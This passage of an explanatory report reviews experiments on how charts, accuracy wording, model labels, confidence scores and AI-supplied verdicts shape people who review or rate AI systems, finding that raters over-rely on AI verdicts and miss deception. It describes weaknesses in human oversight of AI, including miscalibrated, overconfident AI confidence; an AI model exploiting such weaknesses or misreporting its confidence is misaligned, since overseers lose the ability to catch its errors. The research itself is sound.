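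The study's better-supported finding is that the story mattered about seven times as much as the axis. The chart's design may likewise matter much less to a reviewer who already has a strong view of a model. The participants, however, had never heard of the bird and had only a short text and one chart to judge from.

### When a full axis hides the difference

Starting every axis at zero can hide real changes. Correll and colleagues give the example of a *National Review* chart of global temperatures whose axis started at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which made the warming trend almost impossible to see.

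Safety results often have the same problem because they tend to be close to 0% or 100%. The table shows how tall the bars for the invented safety test would be on a chart 10 centimeters tall.

| Measure | Axis | Incumbent's bar | Candidate's bar | Candidate's height relative to incumbent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 0% to 100% | 0.5 mm | 0.8 mm | 1.6 times |
| Harmful responses | 0% to 1% | 50 mm | 80 mm | 1.6 times |
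| Safe responses | 0% to 100% | 99.5 mm | 99.2 mm | 0.997 times |
| Safe responses | 99% to 100% | 50 mm | 20 mm | 0.4 times |

On a full axis, the bars for harmful responses have the right proportions but are too short to compare. The bars for safe responses are easy to see but look identical, so a reviewer could easily miss that the harmful rate has risen by 60%.

The last chart in the table starts its axis at 99% safe, which is the company's release limit (1% harmful). Each bar therefore shows how much room a model has before it reaches the limit, which is 0.2 points for the candidate and 0.5 for the incumbent. Under a strict zero-baseline rule, the chart is misleading because it makes the incumbent look two and a half times as safe as the candidate, but that ratio is accurate for the room each model has left. There is a similar case for starting a win-rate axis at 50%, where neither model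 is ahead.

The upper limit of an axis also affects how large a value seems. Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *Magnitude Judgements Are Influenced by the Relative Positions of Data Points*, changed the axis limits so that the same data appeared either high or low on a scatter plot. According to the summary in *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025), participants rated magnitudes higher when the points were near the top. The pattern reversed when Bradley and colleagues inverted the axis, which suggests that people judge a value by its position between the ends of the axis, not by its height on the page. A harmful rate of 0.8% would then seem larger on an axis from 0% to 1% than on one from 0% to 10%, although both start at zero.

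The range of a chart's axis can be based on the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results are spread, instead of on zero. Correll and colleagues describe an experiment by Witt in which people made the fewest errors in classifying effects by size when the axis covered 1.5 standard deviations. On such an axis, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally called small, takes up 13% of the chart's height, and a difference of 0.8, called large, takes up 53%.

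This approach would work reasonably well for average quality scores but badly for rare harms, where a difference that is tiny compared with the spread of results may still be serious. Correll and colleagues conclude that designers can't avoid deciding which differences matter. On a release dashboard, whoever sets the axis has therefore made part of that decision before the reviewer sees the chart.

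### Values inside and outside the bar

Bars can also mislead people about the individual results behind an average. Suppose raters score a model's answers from 0 to 100, the average is 62, and the scores are spread symmetrically around it. A score of 52, which falls inside the bar, is then as likely as a score of 72, which falls above it. But Newman and Scholl found in 2012 that people tend to think the value inside the bar is more likely, an error known as the within-the-bar bias. They found that it also affected decisions in a task where participants imagined running a tire company.

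The bias would be most worrying on a chart of average harm. If a bar shows that a model's harmful replies have an average severity of 3 out of 10, a reviewer with this bias would underestimate how common severe replies are relative to mild ones. A bar showing a 54% win rate shouldn't cause the same problem, because each comparison is either a win or a loss and no individual values lie around 54%.

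Kerns and Wilmer described a different mistake in 2021, which they called the bar-tip limit error. Some people take the top of the bar to be the highest value in the data, as if the bar showed a count. Even if only some readers make this error, it could look like a bias that all readers share. If one reader in five put every value below the top of the bar and the other four split the values evenly, readers would on average put 60% of the values below the top.

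The two explanations call for different fixes. Someone who mistakes an average for a maximum may only need a clearer label, but a label probably wouldn't help someone who understands the chart and still pays too much attention to the area inside the bar. Reimann's conference poster, *Perception of means in bar charts*, reports the within-the-bar bias without the bar-tip limit error. If that result holds up, labeling the bar "average" won't be enough to remove the bias.

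### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Many designers add intervals to a chart to keep readers from making too much of a small difference, but the wrong kind of interval can have the opposite effect.

Suppose raters score 1,000 answers from a candidate model and 1,000 from the incumbent. The candidate averages 62 and the incumbent 60, with a standard deviation of 15 for both. The 95% confidence interval for each average extends 1.96 × 15 / √1000, or about 0.9 points, to either side. The candidate's interval runs from 61.1 to 62.9 and the incumbent's from 59.1 to 60.9, so they do not overlap.

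If the scores follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for one new answer extends 1.96 × 15 × √(1 + 1/1000), or about 29 points, on either side of the mean. The candidate's interval runs from about 33 to 91 and the incumbent's from about 31 to 89, so they overlap almost completely. A randomly chosen answer from the candidate would score higher than one from the incumbent only about 54% of the time.

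Both charts are correct. Testing more prompts would shorten the confidence intervals but hardly change the prediction intervals. Readers who mistake confidence intervals for the range of individual results would think that nearly all of the candidate's answers are better than nearly all of the incumbent's.

The axis range can add to the exaggeration. The confidence intervals fit on an axis from 59 to 63, where the gap between the two averages takes up half the height of the chart. The prediction intervals need an axis from about 30 to 92, where the same gap takes up about 3%.

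In one experiment in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020), people who saw confidence intervals gave higher estimates of a treatment's effect than people who saw prediction intervals, and were willing to pay more for the treatment. In a second experiment, rescaling the axis reduced this overestimation, but less than prediction intervals or animations of possible outcomes did, so the scale seems to explain only part of it. Participants who were shown the uncertainty of the average also underestimated how much individual outcomes vary.

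Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. These experts also overestimated effects when a chart showed only the uncertainty about the average. They were more accurate when it also showed the variation in individual outcomes.

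This experiment is probably the most relevant of the chart experiments to release reviewers, since some reviewers are data scientists or have similar training. But the experts were reading about unfamiliar scientific findings, while a reviewer who has read hundreds of a model's answers already has some idea of how much they vary.

A company whose model answers millions of questions has good reason to care about a small improvement in the average, but a reviewer who saw two almost identical prediction intervals might dismiss it. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that dashboards should replace confidence intervals with prediction intervals.

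Predicting a single reply is useless when harms are rare. Each of the two invented models gives safe replies at least 99% of the time, so the best prediction for the next reply from either one is "safe". A forecast for many replies would be more useful to the reviewer. If real prompts resembled the test prompts and the measured rates were exactly right, a million prompts would lead to about 8,000 harmful replies from the candidate and 5,000 from the incumbent.

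### Seeing a difference and acting on it

An exaggerated impression matters in practice only if it changes what someone does. If a company releases every candidate that wins more than 51% of its comparisons, a reviewer will make the same recommendation whether they think 54% is a huge lead or a small one. The impression is more likely to matter when there is no fixed rule and the reviewer has to weigh a gain on one chart against a loss on another. For example, the candidate's win rate could fill two thirds of its chart while the rise in harmful responses takes up a fraction of a millimeter on the next.

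Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested how perception and decisions are related. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, estimated effect sizes and made decisions from charts that showed uncertainty in four ways, each with and without a mark for the average. Marking the average slightly biased both the estimates and the decisions. Kale and colleagues had expected this kind of problem because readers can use the distance between two averages as a shortcut and overlook the uncertainty.

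However, the charts that produced the least biased estimates did not produce the best decisions, and many people who estimated the effect badly still decided well. One reason may be that estimating an effect requires getting its size roughly right, while a yes-or-no decision only requires knowing which side of a cut-off it falls on.

The results on truncated axes don't show how many bad release decisions those axes would cause. A rise of 0.36 on a five-point scale shows that an axis affects impressions, but that effect might change many recommendations or none. A company that wants to know which chart leads to better recommendations would have to test the recommendations themselves, because the chart that staff read most accurately might not lead to the best ones.

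These experiments also can't show what happens when people use the same display for months. Long and Kay's participants typically finished in 17 minutes and got feedback only on four practice questions. A release reviewer has time to learn that a bar two thirds of the way up the win-rate chart usually means a modest lead, and may stop being impressed by it.

That kind of learning depends on the scale staying the same, and some charting software adjusts the axis to fit the data. One month it might draw a 54% win rate on an axis from 50% to 56%, and the next month a 51% win rate on an axis from 50% to 51.5%. Both bars would fill two thirds of the chart's height, so a reviewer who had learned to judge by height would rate the two results equally.

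## Experiments on describing an AI system's accuracy

Overseers also get results as a single figure in a sentence, where there is no chart axis to distort them. One report might describe a system as "95% accurate" and another might give the same result as "5% errors". These are attribute frames, like "75% lean" and "25% fat" for ground beef. Researchers have mostly studied this framing with members of the public and students who use or choose a decision aid, an AI system that advises on a task such as approving loans. These participants typically spent minutes with an unfamiliar system, while a release reviewer may have followed a model for months.

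### Accuracy rates and error rates

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025), 468 people on Prolific acted as deployers, who pick an AI system for an organization to use. This task is fairly close to a release reviewer's. Participants chose among three systems. System A was right 75% of the time and fully transparent, so people could follow how it reached its results. System B was right 85% of the time and partly transparent, and system C was right 95% of the time but not transparent. About half of the participants saw these accuracy rates, while the rest saw error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%.

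The researchers expected error rates to push people toward system C, because thinking about errors might make them more averse to losses. Error rates might also make C's advantage look larger, since C is only 12% more accurate than B but makes a third as many errors.

The wording had no significant effect on the choice. The odds of preferring a more accurate system were 0.81 times as high among people who saw accuracy rates as among those who saw error rates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.14. If half of the people who saw error rates chose one of the more accurate systems, this estimate would mean that about 45% of those who saw accuracy rates did so, with an interval from 37% to 53%. A moderate effect in the expected direction is therefore still possible.

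The wording affected how people rated the system they had picked. On scales from 1 to 5, people who saw accuracy rates rated its competence 0.17 points higher, after adjustment for which system they chose, and their trust in it 0.18 points higher. The difference in trust is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw accuracy rates would report more trust about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

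That sounds negligible, but the ratings of competence provide a useful comparison. People who chose the 85% system rated its competence 0.17 points higher than people who chose the 75% system rated theirs. So the change of wording was associated with as large a difference in perceived competence as ten points of accuracy. (People chose their own systems, so the second difference may partly reflect who chose what.)

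Hunsicker and colleagues excluded 50 people who failed checks on the setting or on whether they had seen accuracy or error rates. The results therefore describe people who remembered the wording, which could have made its effect look larger. Both groups also saw the figures as counts, such as 85 correct predictions in 100 cases, which may have reduced the effect by making the two descriptions feel more alike.

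Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) also found evidence that wording affects choices, though apparently not every choice. In an experiment with 91 people, framing effects appeared in four of ten matched pairs of choices. Some of these effects are probably real, because if the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, four or more false alarms would occur in only about one in a thousand such experiments.

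People might also choose the system with the largest printed number. That is the best system in a list of accuracy rates but the worst in a list of error rates. Someone who chose this way would switch systems when the wording changed, and an experimenter could mistake this for a response to the words "accuracy" and "error". Hunsicker and colleagues' results count against a strong version of this explanation. If many people had followed the larger number, system C should have been more popular with people who saw accuracy rates, but the estimate suggests it was slightly less popular with them. A direct test would keep the word "errors" and change only the size of the numbers, for example by comparing "5 errors in 100" with "50 errors in 1,000".

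### Accepting one system's advice

Wording seems to matter more when people decide whether to accept advice from a single system. Kim and Song (2020) tested this in *The effect of message framing and timing* by having people solve a problem with help from an AI. According to Hunsicker and colleagues, participants accepted its suggestions more readily when they read that it had an 80% accuracy rate than when they read that it had a 20% error rate. Hunsicker and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Septiari and Goedono that found a similar result for a decision aid described as "correct in 8 out of 10 cases" or "incorrect in 2 out of 10".

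But Kim and Song found that people accepted the AI's suggestions most when they saw no performance figure at all. One plausible reason is that even the more flattering wording, "80% accurate", implies that a fifth of the suggestions are wrong. This may disappoint people who expect software to be nearly perfect.

An accuracy figure adds information, so the higher acceptance without one isn't purely a framing effect. People may reasonably accept less advice after learning that a fifth of it is wrong. As with Hsee's dinnerware, a release report could look better if it left out a mediocre score. Experienced reviewers might well be suspicious of a missing score, but Kim and Song's participants had no list of expected tests to check against.

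Li, Ye and colleagues found no framing effect when people worked with an automated car (*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust in Human-Vehicle Collaboration*, 2025). Thirty people, nearly all students, each completed 16 drives in a simulator. Before each drive, a screen described the system in words instead of percentages. In one group, for example, it was described as having either a "relatively high" chance of success or a "relatively low" chance of failure. As the car approached an intersection in fog, the system reported whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or driving on. The participant then had seven seconds to decide.

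Average trust was 3.47 out of 5 after the positive description and 3.56 after the negative one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.092) and was in the opposite direction from the usual effect. The wording also didn't significantly change how often people followed the system's suggestion.

The system's reliability mattered far more. Its suggestions were right on 50%, 75% or 100% of drives, depending on the group. Average trust rose from 3.09 in the 50% group to 4.05 in the 100% group, and the share of suggestions that people followed rose from 52% to 100%. The groups also read different descriptions, so experience with the system may not explain the whole difference. Still, people who could look at the road had good reason to give more weight to what they saw there than to a sentence they had read a minute earlier.

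### How much a stated percentage counts

In a second experiment, Kamada, Wang and Yuizono found that the 20 participants gave high stated accuracies too little weight in their choices. They estimated γ, the parameter for this distortion in prospect theory's weighting formula, at 0.751. A value of 1 would mean that people weight every percentage at face value, and lower values mean more distortion.

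The table applies their estimate to the three systems from Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment.

| System | Stated accuracy | Weight | Stated error rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0.66 | 25% | 0.29 |
| B | 85% | 0.76 | 15% | 0.21 |
| C | 95% | 0.88 | 5% | 0.10 |

A person with these weights who reads "95% accurate" chooses as if the system were right about 88% of the time, and one who reads "5% errors" chooses as if it were wrong about 10% of the time. Either way, the person treats the system as if it made roughly twice as many mistakes as it does. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a larger distortion from their students' choices between gambles, where a 95% chance of a gain got a weight of 0.79.

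Weighting can't explain why positive wording sometimes makes a system more attractive. If the same γ applies to both descriptions, "95% accurate" implies a 12% chance of failure and "5% errors" implies 10%, so the positive wording should make the system look slightly worse. The extra trust that Hunsicker and colleagues measured must come from something else, such as the more pleasant associations of the word "accuracy".

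The formula predicts that some ten-point improvements will impress people more than others. Going from 85% to 95% adds about 0.13 to the weight, while going from 75% to 85% adds 0.09. A reviewer who weighted percentages this way would give too much credit for improvements near the top of the scale and too little for equal improvements in the middle. But the estimate of γ comes from only 20 participants, and it could easily be quite different for people who work with accuracy figures every day.

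Underweighting isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who believes a stated 95% and gives it a weight of 0.88 will make the same choices as someone who weights probabilities perfectly but expects the system to be right only 88% of the time in practice. The second person may be right, since developers measure accuracy on test cases and real cases are often harder. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask both what they would choose and what accuracy they expect.

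### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large experiments in which laypeople saw a model's predictions and could revise their own. The researchers told participants how accurate the model had been on test data and varied how accurate it was on the predictions they saw. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on the observed accuracy.

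*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarizes the size of these effects in work by Yin and colleagues, whose participants predicted whether someone would want to see a date again. Without a stated accuracy, participants' final answers matched the model's about 75% of the time, and they switched to its answer in 30% of the cases where they had first disagreed. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had no effect, while stating 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%. Learning midway how well the model had actually done canceled out the effect of the stated accuracy.

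Overruling an accurate model improves a person's accuracy only if they can pick out its mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, and a person overrules it on a fifth of them with no idea which of its answers are wrong. The person is right only 77% of the time (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5%), compared with 95% for someone who always follows the model.

Gaole He and colleagues suspected that people might not understand what a percentage like 75% means in practice. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also learned that the system was 75% accurate. A third learned the accuracy and also read an analogy comparing it with that of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

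Stating the accuracy made no significant difference to how much people relied on the system. The group that saw only the advice got 54% of decisions right and the group that saw the 75% figure got 55%. The group with analogies did significantly worse, at 48%. (The system itself was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%.)

People interpreted the analogies differently. One participant distrusted weather forecasts and therefore distrusted the system, while others didn't know how punctual French trains were. Of the 102 people who read an analogy, 14 said the percentage on its own had been clear enough. In a follow-up with 248 people, He and colleagues showed each person analogies from different domains and again found that the analogies weren't enough to make people rely on the system appropriately.

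So misunderstanding the percentage probably wasn't the main obstacle. He and colleagues think people overestimated their own skill at judging loans, which would explain why they kept overruling a system that did better than they did. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice got only 43% of the decisions right, partly because the researchers had deliberately included hard applications. To use a system's stated accuracy, people also need to know how accurate they are themselves.

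Yin and colleagues' results on feedback probably don't help a release reviewer much, because the reviewer has to decide before anyone can see how the candidate model performs in public use. The reviewer does have experience of earlier models, and if test scores predicted those models' real behavior well, it makes sense to trust the scores again. A new test has no such record, so a reviewer looking at one is in much the same position as a participant who sees only the stated figure.

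### Calling a model advanced

Release documents also describe models without scores, in phrases such as "our most advanced model". Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) tested such a label in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*. They recruited 42 students from computer science courses for a practice job interview, after which the students rated how concise and how anxious their own answers had been, on scales from 0 to 100.

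The students then read about an AI system that would rate the same interview. Half learned that a graduate student had used 150 interview transcripts to build it as a decision tree, a simple kind of model. The other half learned that Meta had built it as a neural network, trained it on 63 million news articles and then adjusted it on more than 100 interview transcripts. The screen labeled the first model's complexity "Basic" and the second's "Advanced". Neither model existed, and the researchers produced all the ratings by hand, using the same procedure for both groups.

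Students who thought the model was advanced gave ratings closer to the system's than the other students did. They also moved further toward the system's rating when they rated an answer a second time. They agreed more with its written advice and were more willing to apply it, but they didn't report significantly more trust in the system. Asking only about trust would therefore have missed most of the effect.

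Chu and colleagues tested six outcomes and found four significant differences. With a strict correction for six tests, only the two based on the students' numerical ratings would remain significant. These two are the most interesting for AI oversight because they show people changing a judgment to match a system's verdict.

It's less clear that the students did anything wrong. A model from a large company with far more training data might well be better, so someone who knows nothing else about two systems could sensibly give its ratings more weight. The experiment also changed the developer, algorithm and data together, so it can't isolate the effect of the word "advanced". And the students had to pass a short quiz about the description before continuing, which presumably made them read it more carefully than most people read the introduction of a report.

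### Confidence in a single answer

A stated accuracy is an average over many answers. Some decision aids also show a confidence score for each answer, such as "80% sure", which could help people decide when to follow the system. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers scored 80% are correct.

Poorly calibrated scores can mislead people even if they understand what the scores are supposed to mean. Suppose someone expects to be right about 75% of the time on a certain kind of question. They may reasonably overrule a system that reports 70% confidence and follow one that reports 80%. But if the second system is right only 70% of the time, they will be following a system that is less accurate than they expect to be themselves.

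In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every participant, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average confidence displayed | AI's accuracy | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in participants' accuracy |
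|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 7.2 points |

All three groups benefited from the AI, but scores that were ten points too high or too low reduced the benefit by roughly 40%. Participants with the overconfident AI followed more of its wrong suggestions, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct ones. Only about a quarter of people in these two groups noticed the problem, and most thought the scores were about right.

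Li, Yang and colleagues then told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on each practice question and on the AI's overall performance. About three quarters of people with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem, and people with an overconfident AI followed fewer wrong suggestions. But they also came to distrust its answers and rejected more of the right ones, so their results didn't improve significantly. People apparently took the information as a reason to doubt the AI in general, when ideally they would have adjusted its scores, for example by subtracting ten points if the scores were ten points too high.

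The groups' scores matched the AI's accuracy only on average, which is a fairly weak standard. An AI that displayed 70% for every photograph would meet it, but its scores wouldn't help anyone find the mistakes. To be useful, confidence scores must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and a dashboard that reports only average confidence can't show whether they are.

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a model's confidence changed how accurate people thought the model was as a whole. But its stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence than its confidence did on whether people followed its predictions and how much they trusted it, especially once they had seen it perform.

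### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement may be noise. An experiment that shows each person one wording would need about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust as small as the one Hunsicker and colleagues found. They had roughly 230 per group, and Chu and colleagues had 21. Experiments this small will often miss a small effect, and tend to exaggerate it when they find one.

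The effect of wording probably also depends on the task. Hunsicker and colleagues used the same kind of wording for all three systems, so if the word "accuracy" makes every system seem slightly more competent, it won't change which one looks best. Kim and Song's participants had only one AI and chose whether to accept its suggestion, so a slightly better impression could change their decision. Wording should therefore affect reviewers less when they compare a candidate with the incumbent in the same terms than when they approve or reject one candidate on its own. Comparison loses this advantage if one row of the dashboard shows safe responses and the next shows harmful ones.

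The effects also depend on what the experimenters measured. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, wording changed trust but not choices, while the "advanced" label changed students' ratings but not their reported trust. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues also found gaps between what people say about an AI and how they use it. A company that asks its reviewers how much they trust a dashboard may learn little about how the dashboard affects their recommendations.

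It's harder to say what higher stakes would do. Li, Ye and colleagues expected framing to matter more in risky tasks such as driving, but found no effect, and their collisions were simulated. In the study by He and colleagues, people were paid £0.10 for each correct loan decision. Hunsicker and colleagues told some participants that they alone were responsible for their choice and would have to justify it. These participants seemed more inclined to pick an accurate system, but the result was no longer significant after excluding those who had failed a check on this instruction. None of these studies gave participants responsibility comparable to that of releasing a model to millions of people.

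Watching a system work can weaken the influence of a description, as it did for Yin and colleagues' participants, but only if people can tell whether the system is right. A driver, for example, can see whether there is a pedestrian at the intersection. Chu and colleagues' students were still affected by the label even though they read 12 sets of ratings from the supposed AI, perhaps because nobody can look up how anxious an interview answer really was. AI raters can check a sum or run a piece of code, but many of the outputs they judge are harder to verify, such as whether a reply to a grieving user was kind enough.

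## Experiments with people who rate AI outputs

In most of the experiments on accuracy figures and labels, participants read a description of an AI system and then judged the system or took its advice. Raters instead judge individual outputs, often with extra material on the screen, such as another model's opinion. Several research teams have varied this material while keeping the outputs the same. Most of their participants were paid online workers, who are more like the raters at AI companies than like release reviewers.

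The extra material can be a verdict, a metric or evidence. A verdict answers the rater's question, such as "accurate" for someone checking a fact. A metric is a number, such as a quality score, that is relevant to the question but doesn't answer it. Evidence is material the rater could use to work out the answer, such as a quotation from a web page. Many screens combine these types, and an AI's written reasoning usually contains both evidence and an argument for a verdict.

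### Ten displays for the same fact-checks

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ten displays for checking facts. Each rater judged whether a sentence from a reply by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate, and could search the web. The researchers scored the ratings against the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking.

An AI fact-checker supplied the extra material. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with this answer.

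The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while individual raters working alone averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, and people did better. The comparison of displays focuses on these hard cases, where a company has the most reason to ask a person.

About 72 people used each display, and nobody used more than one. One group had no AI help. Eight groups saw different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw two outputs from the fact-checker, an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it wasn't.

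Only the display that showed search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, made raters significantly more accurate than no help. Raters who saw it were right 73.3% of the time. For raters without help, the paper gives 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in its statistical appendix. The table uses the lower figure because it fits the separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

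| Display | Raters' accuracy where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All 280 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is implied by the other two figures in its row.)

The last row shows a large benefit and a large harm that mostly cancel out. In 100 hard cases, the AI is right about 60 times. Raters who see its reasoning and verdict get roughly nine more of those 60 right than they would alone. The AI is wrong in the other 40, and raters get six or seven more of those wrong because they accept its mistakes. This is over-reliance, which means following an AI when it is wrong and one's own judgment would have done better. The net gain is two or three correct ratings in 100, too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish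 from chance.

Raters agreed with 86% of the AI's correct verdicts and only about 55% of its wrong ones, so they weren't following it blindly. But they had disagreed with more of the wrong verdicts when they worked without help.

If each display's effects stayed the same as the AI improved, the display with verdicts would produce the higher average accuracy once the AI was right more than about three quarters of the time. But raters would still catch only 45% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 61.5% when working alone. A company that compared displays on ordinary sentences, where this fact-checker is right 87.7% of the time, could easily choose the one that makes raters worse at catching errors.

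Showing the AI's actual confidence did not solve the problem either. In these cases the display would have reported low confidence, yet raters who saw the confidence score alongside the verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong. A verdict alone had no significant effect on those cases, and neither did reasoning without a verdict. However, one of these two results only narrowly missed significance, so they don't establish that either display is safe.

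Every AI display carried warnings that the material could be misleading, and raters learned in the tutorial that the AI made mistakes. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered raters double their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct, but raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Rushing probably didn't cause this, since every form of help made raters slower.

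The advantage of quotations is less certain than the harm from verdicts. Its p-value was 0.023, which would not be significant after a strict correction for the nine displays the researchers compared with the unaided group. The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts on cases the AI got wrong (p < 0.001) would remain significant after the same correction.

### What changes with practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who had by then gained more fact-checking experience from this project and other teams' tasks. About 471 people used each of four displays. Raters without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 hard cases, up from 67.3% in the earlier round. Showing quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. Raters with the full display, which included the verdict and the confidence score, were right on only 70.0%, significantly worse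 than raters without help.

The likely reason is that practiced raters had more accuracy to lose. The AI was still right on about 60% of these cases, so a rater who could get 74% right alone would benefit from its verdicts only by telling the correct ones from the wrong ones. Practice apparently improved people's fact-checking more than their judgment of when to trust the AI.

Practice also makes one of the paper's more hopeful results harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues tried letting the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and a majority of raters decide the other 280. This method was right on 89.3% of all sentences with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, while many of the raters who saw quotations had taken part before. In the later round, when both groups had practice,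 the method was right on 90.3% of sentences with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations.

Raters weren't randomly assigned to practice, and some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Still, a company's raters may do the same task for months, so the later round is probably the better guide to how they would respond. A company also can't test a rating screen once on new recruits and assume the result will hold for them a few months later.

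### Two answers instead of one

Showing raters a second answer might stop them from accepting the first uncritically. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the display with two opposing arguments avoided over-reliance but gave no benefit where the AI was right. Raters who saw it were right 64.9% of the time, which was slightly but not significantly worse than with no help. They may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display.

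*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 192 people, who answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it did significantly worse, at 69%. A second group also read the model's arguments for both answers and reached 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

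In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

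Most of that gain came from questions where the model's main answer was right. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those and by a nonsignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong. Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance, but their averages don't show over-reliance in the strict sense, because people did no worse on the model's mistakes than they had without help. The second answer did little to help them find those mistakes.

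Looking through individual cases, Xu and colleagues noticed that participants tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. This observation is qualitative and comes from laypeople; experts might treat the two answers more evenly. But it suggests that designers who add an alternative to a screen can't assume people will consider it fairly.

In another of their displays, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, and people helped with the ones where its confidence was lowest. This raised accuracy on some tasks, including questions about long texts, but made no difference on three sets of questions about deception, a failure that should interest red-teamers. For a conversation about gardening, the model might produce small questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously,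 so people could answer every question on the screen correctly and still miss the deception.

### Deferring when the answer is out of reach

Some raters follow an AI because they have no better way to answer. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than the model or unaided people. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation, that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

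A person and a model can do better together than either alone, even if the person never cross-examines the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses on the rest, which gives 55% correct. A model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses the model's answers in place of guesses, they get 79% without finding a flaw in anything the model wrote. If the model improves to 95%, the pair gets 97%, so the person adds only two points. Every remaining mistake is on a question the person didn't know the answer to, so they had no way to notice it.

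The transcripts fit this account for one of the two tests, a set of factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. If cross-examination had been the main reason participants succeeded, longer conversations should have been associated with better answers. But people may send more messages about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that they were deferring. In the other test, which used stories too long to read in the time allowed, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy.

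Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment that gave people far more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. Half also saw GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. The researchers told everyone that the model was right most of the time but not always.

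GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants finished with 74% correct without the research suggestions and 73% with them. On average, about 16 hours of research per person produced no better answers than accepting GPT-4's answer every time. The suggestions were part of the problem, since experts judged that only 39% of those for the questions GPT-4 got wrong would help a non-expert find the right answer.

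Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

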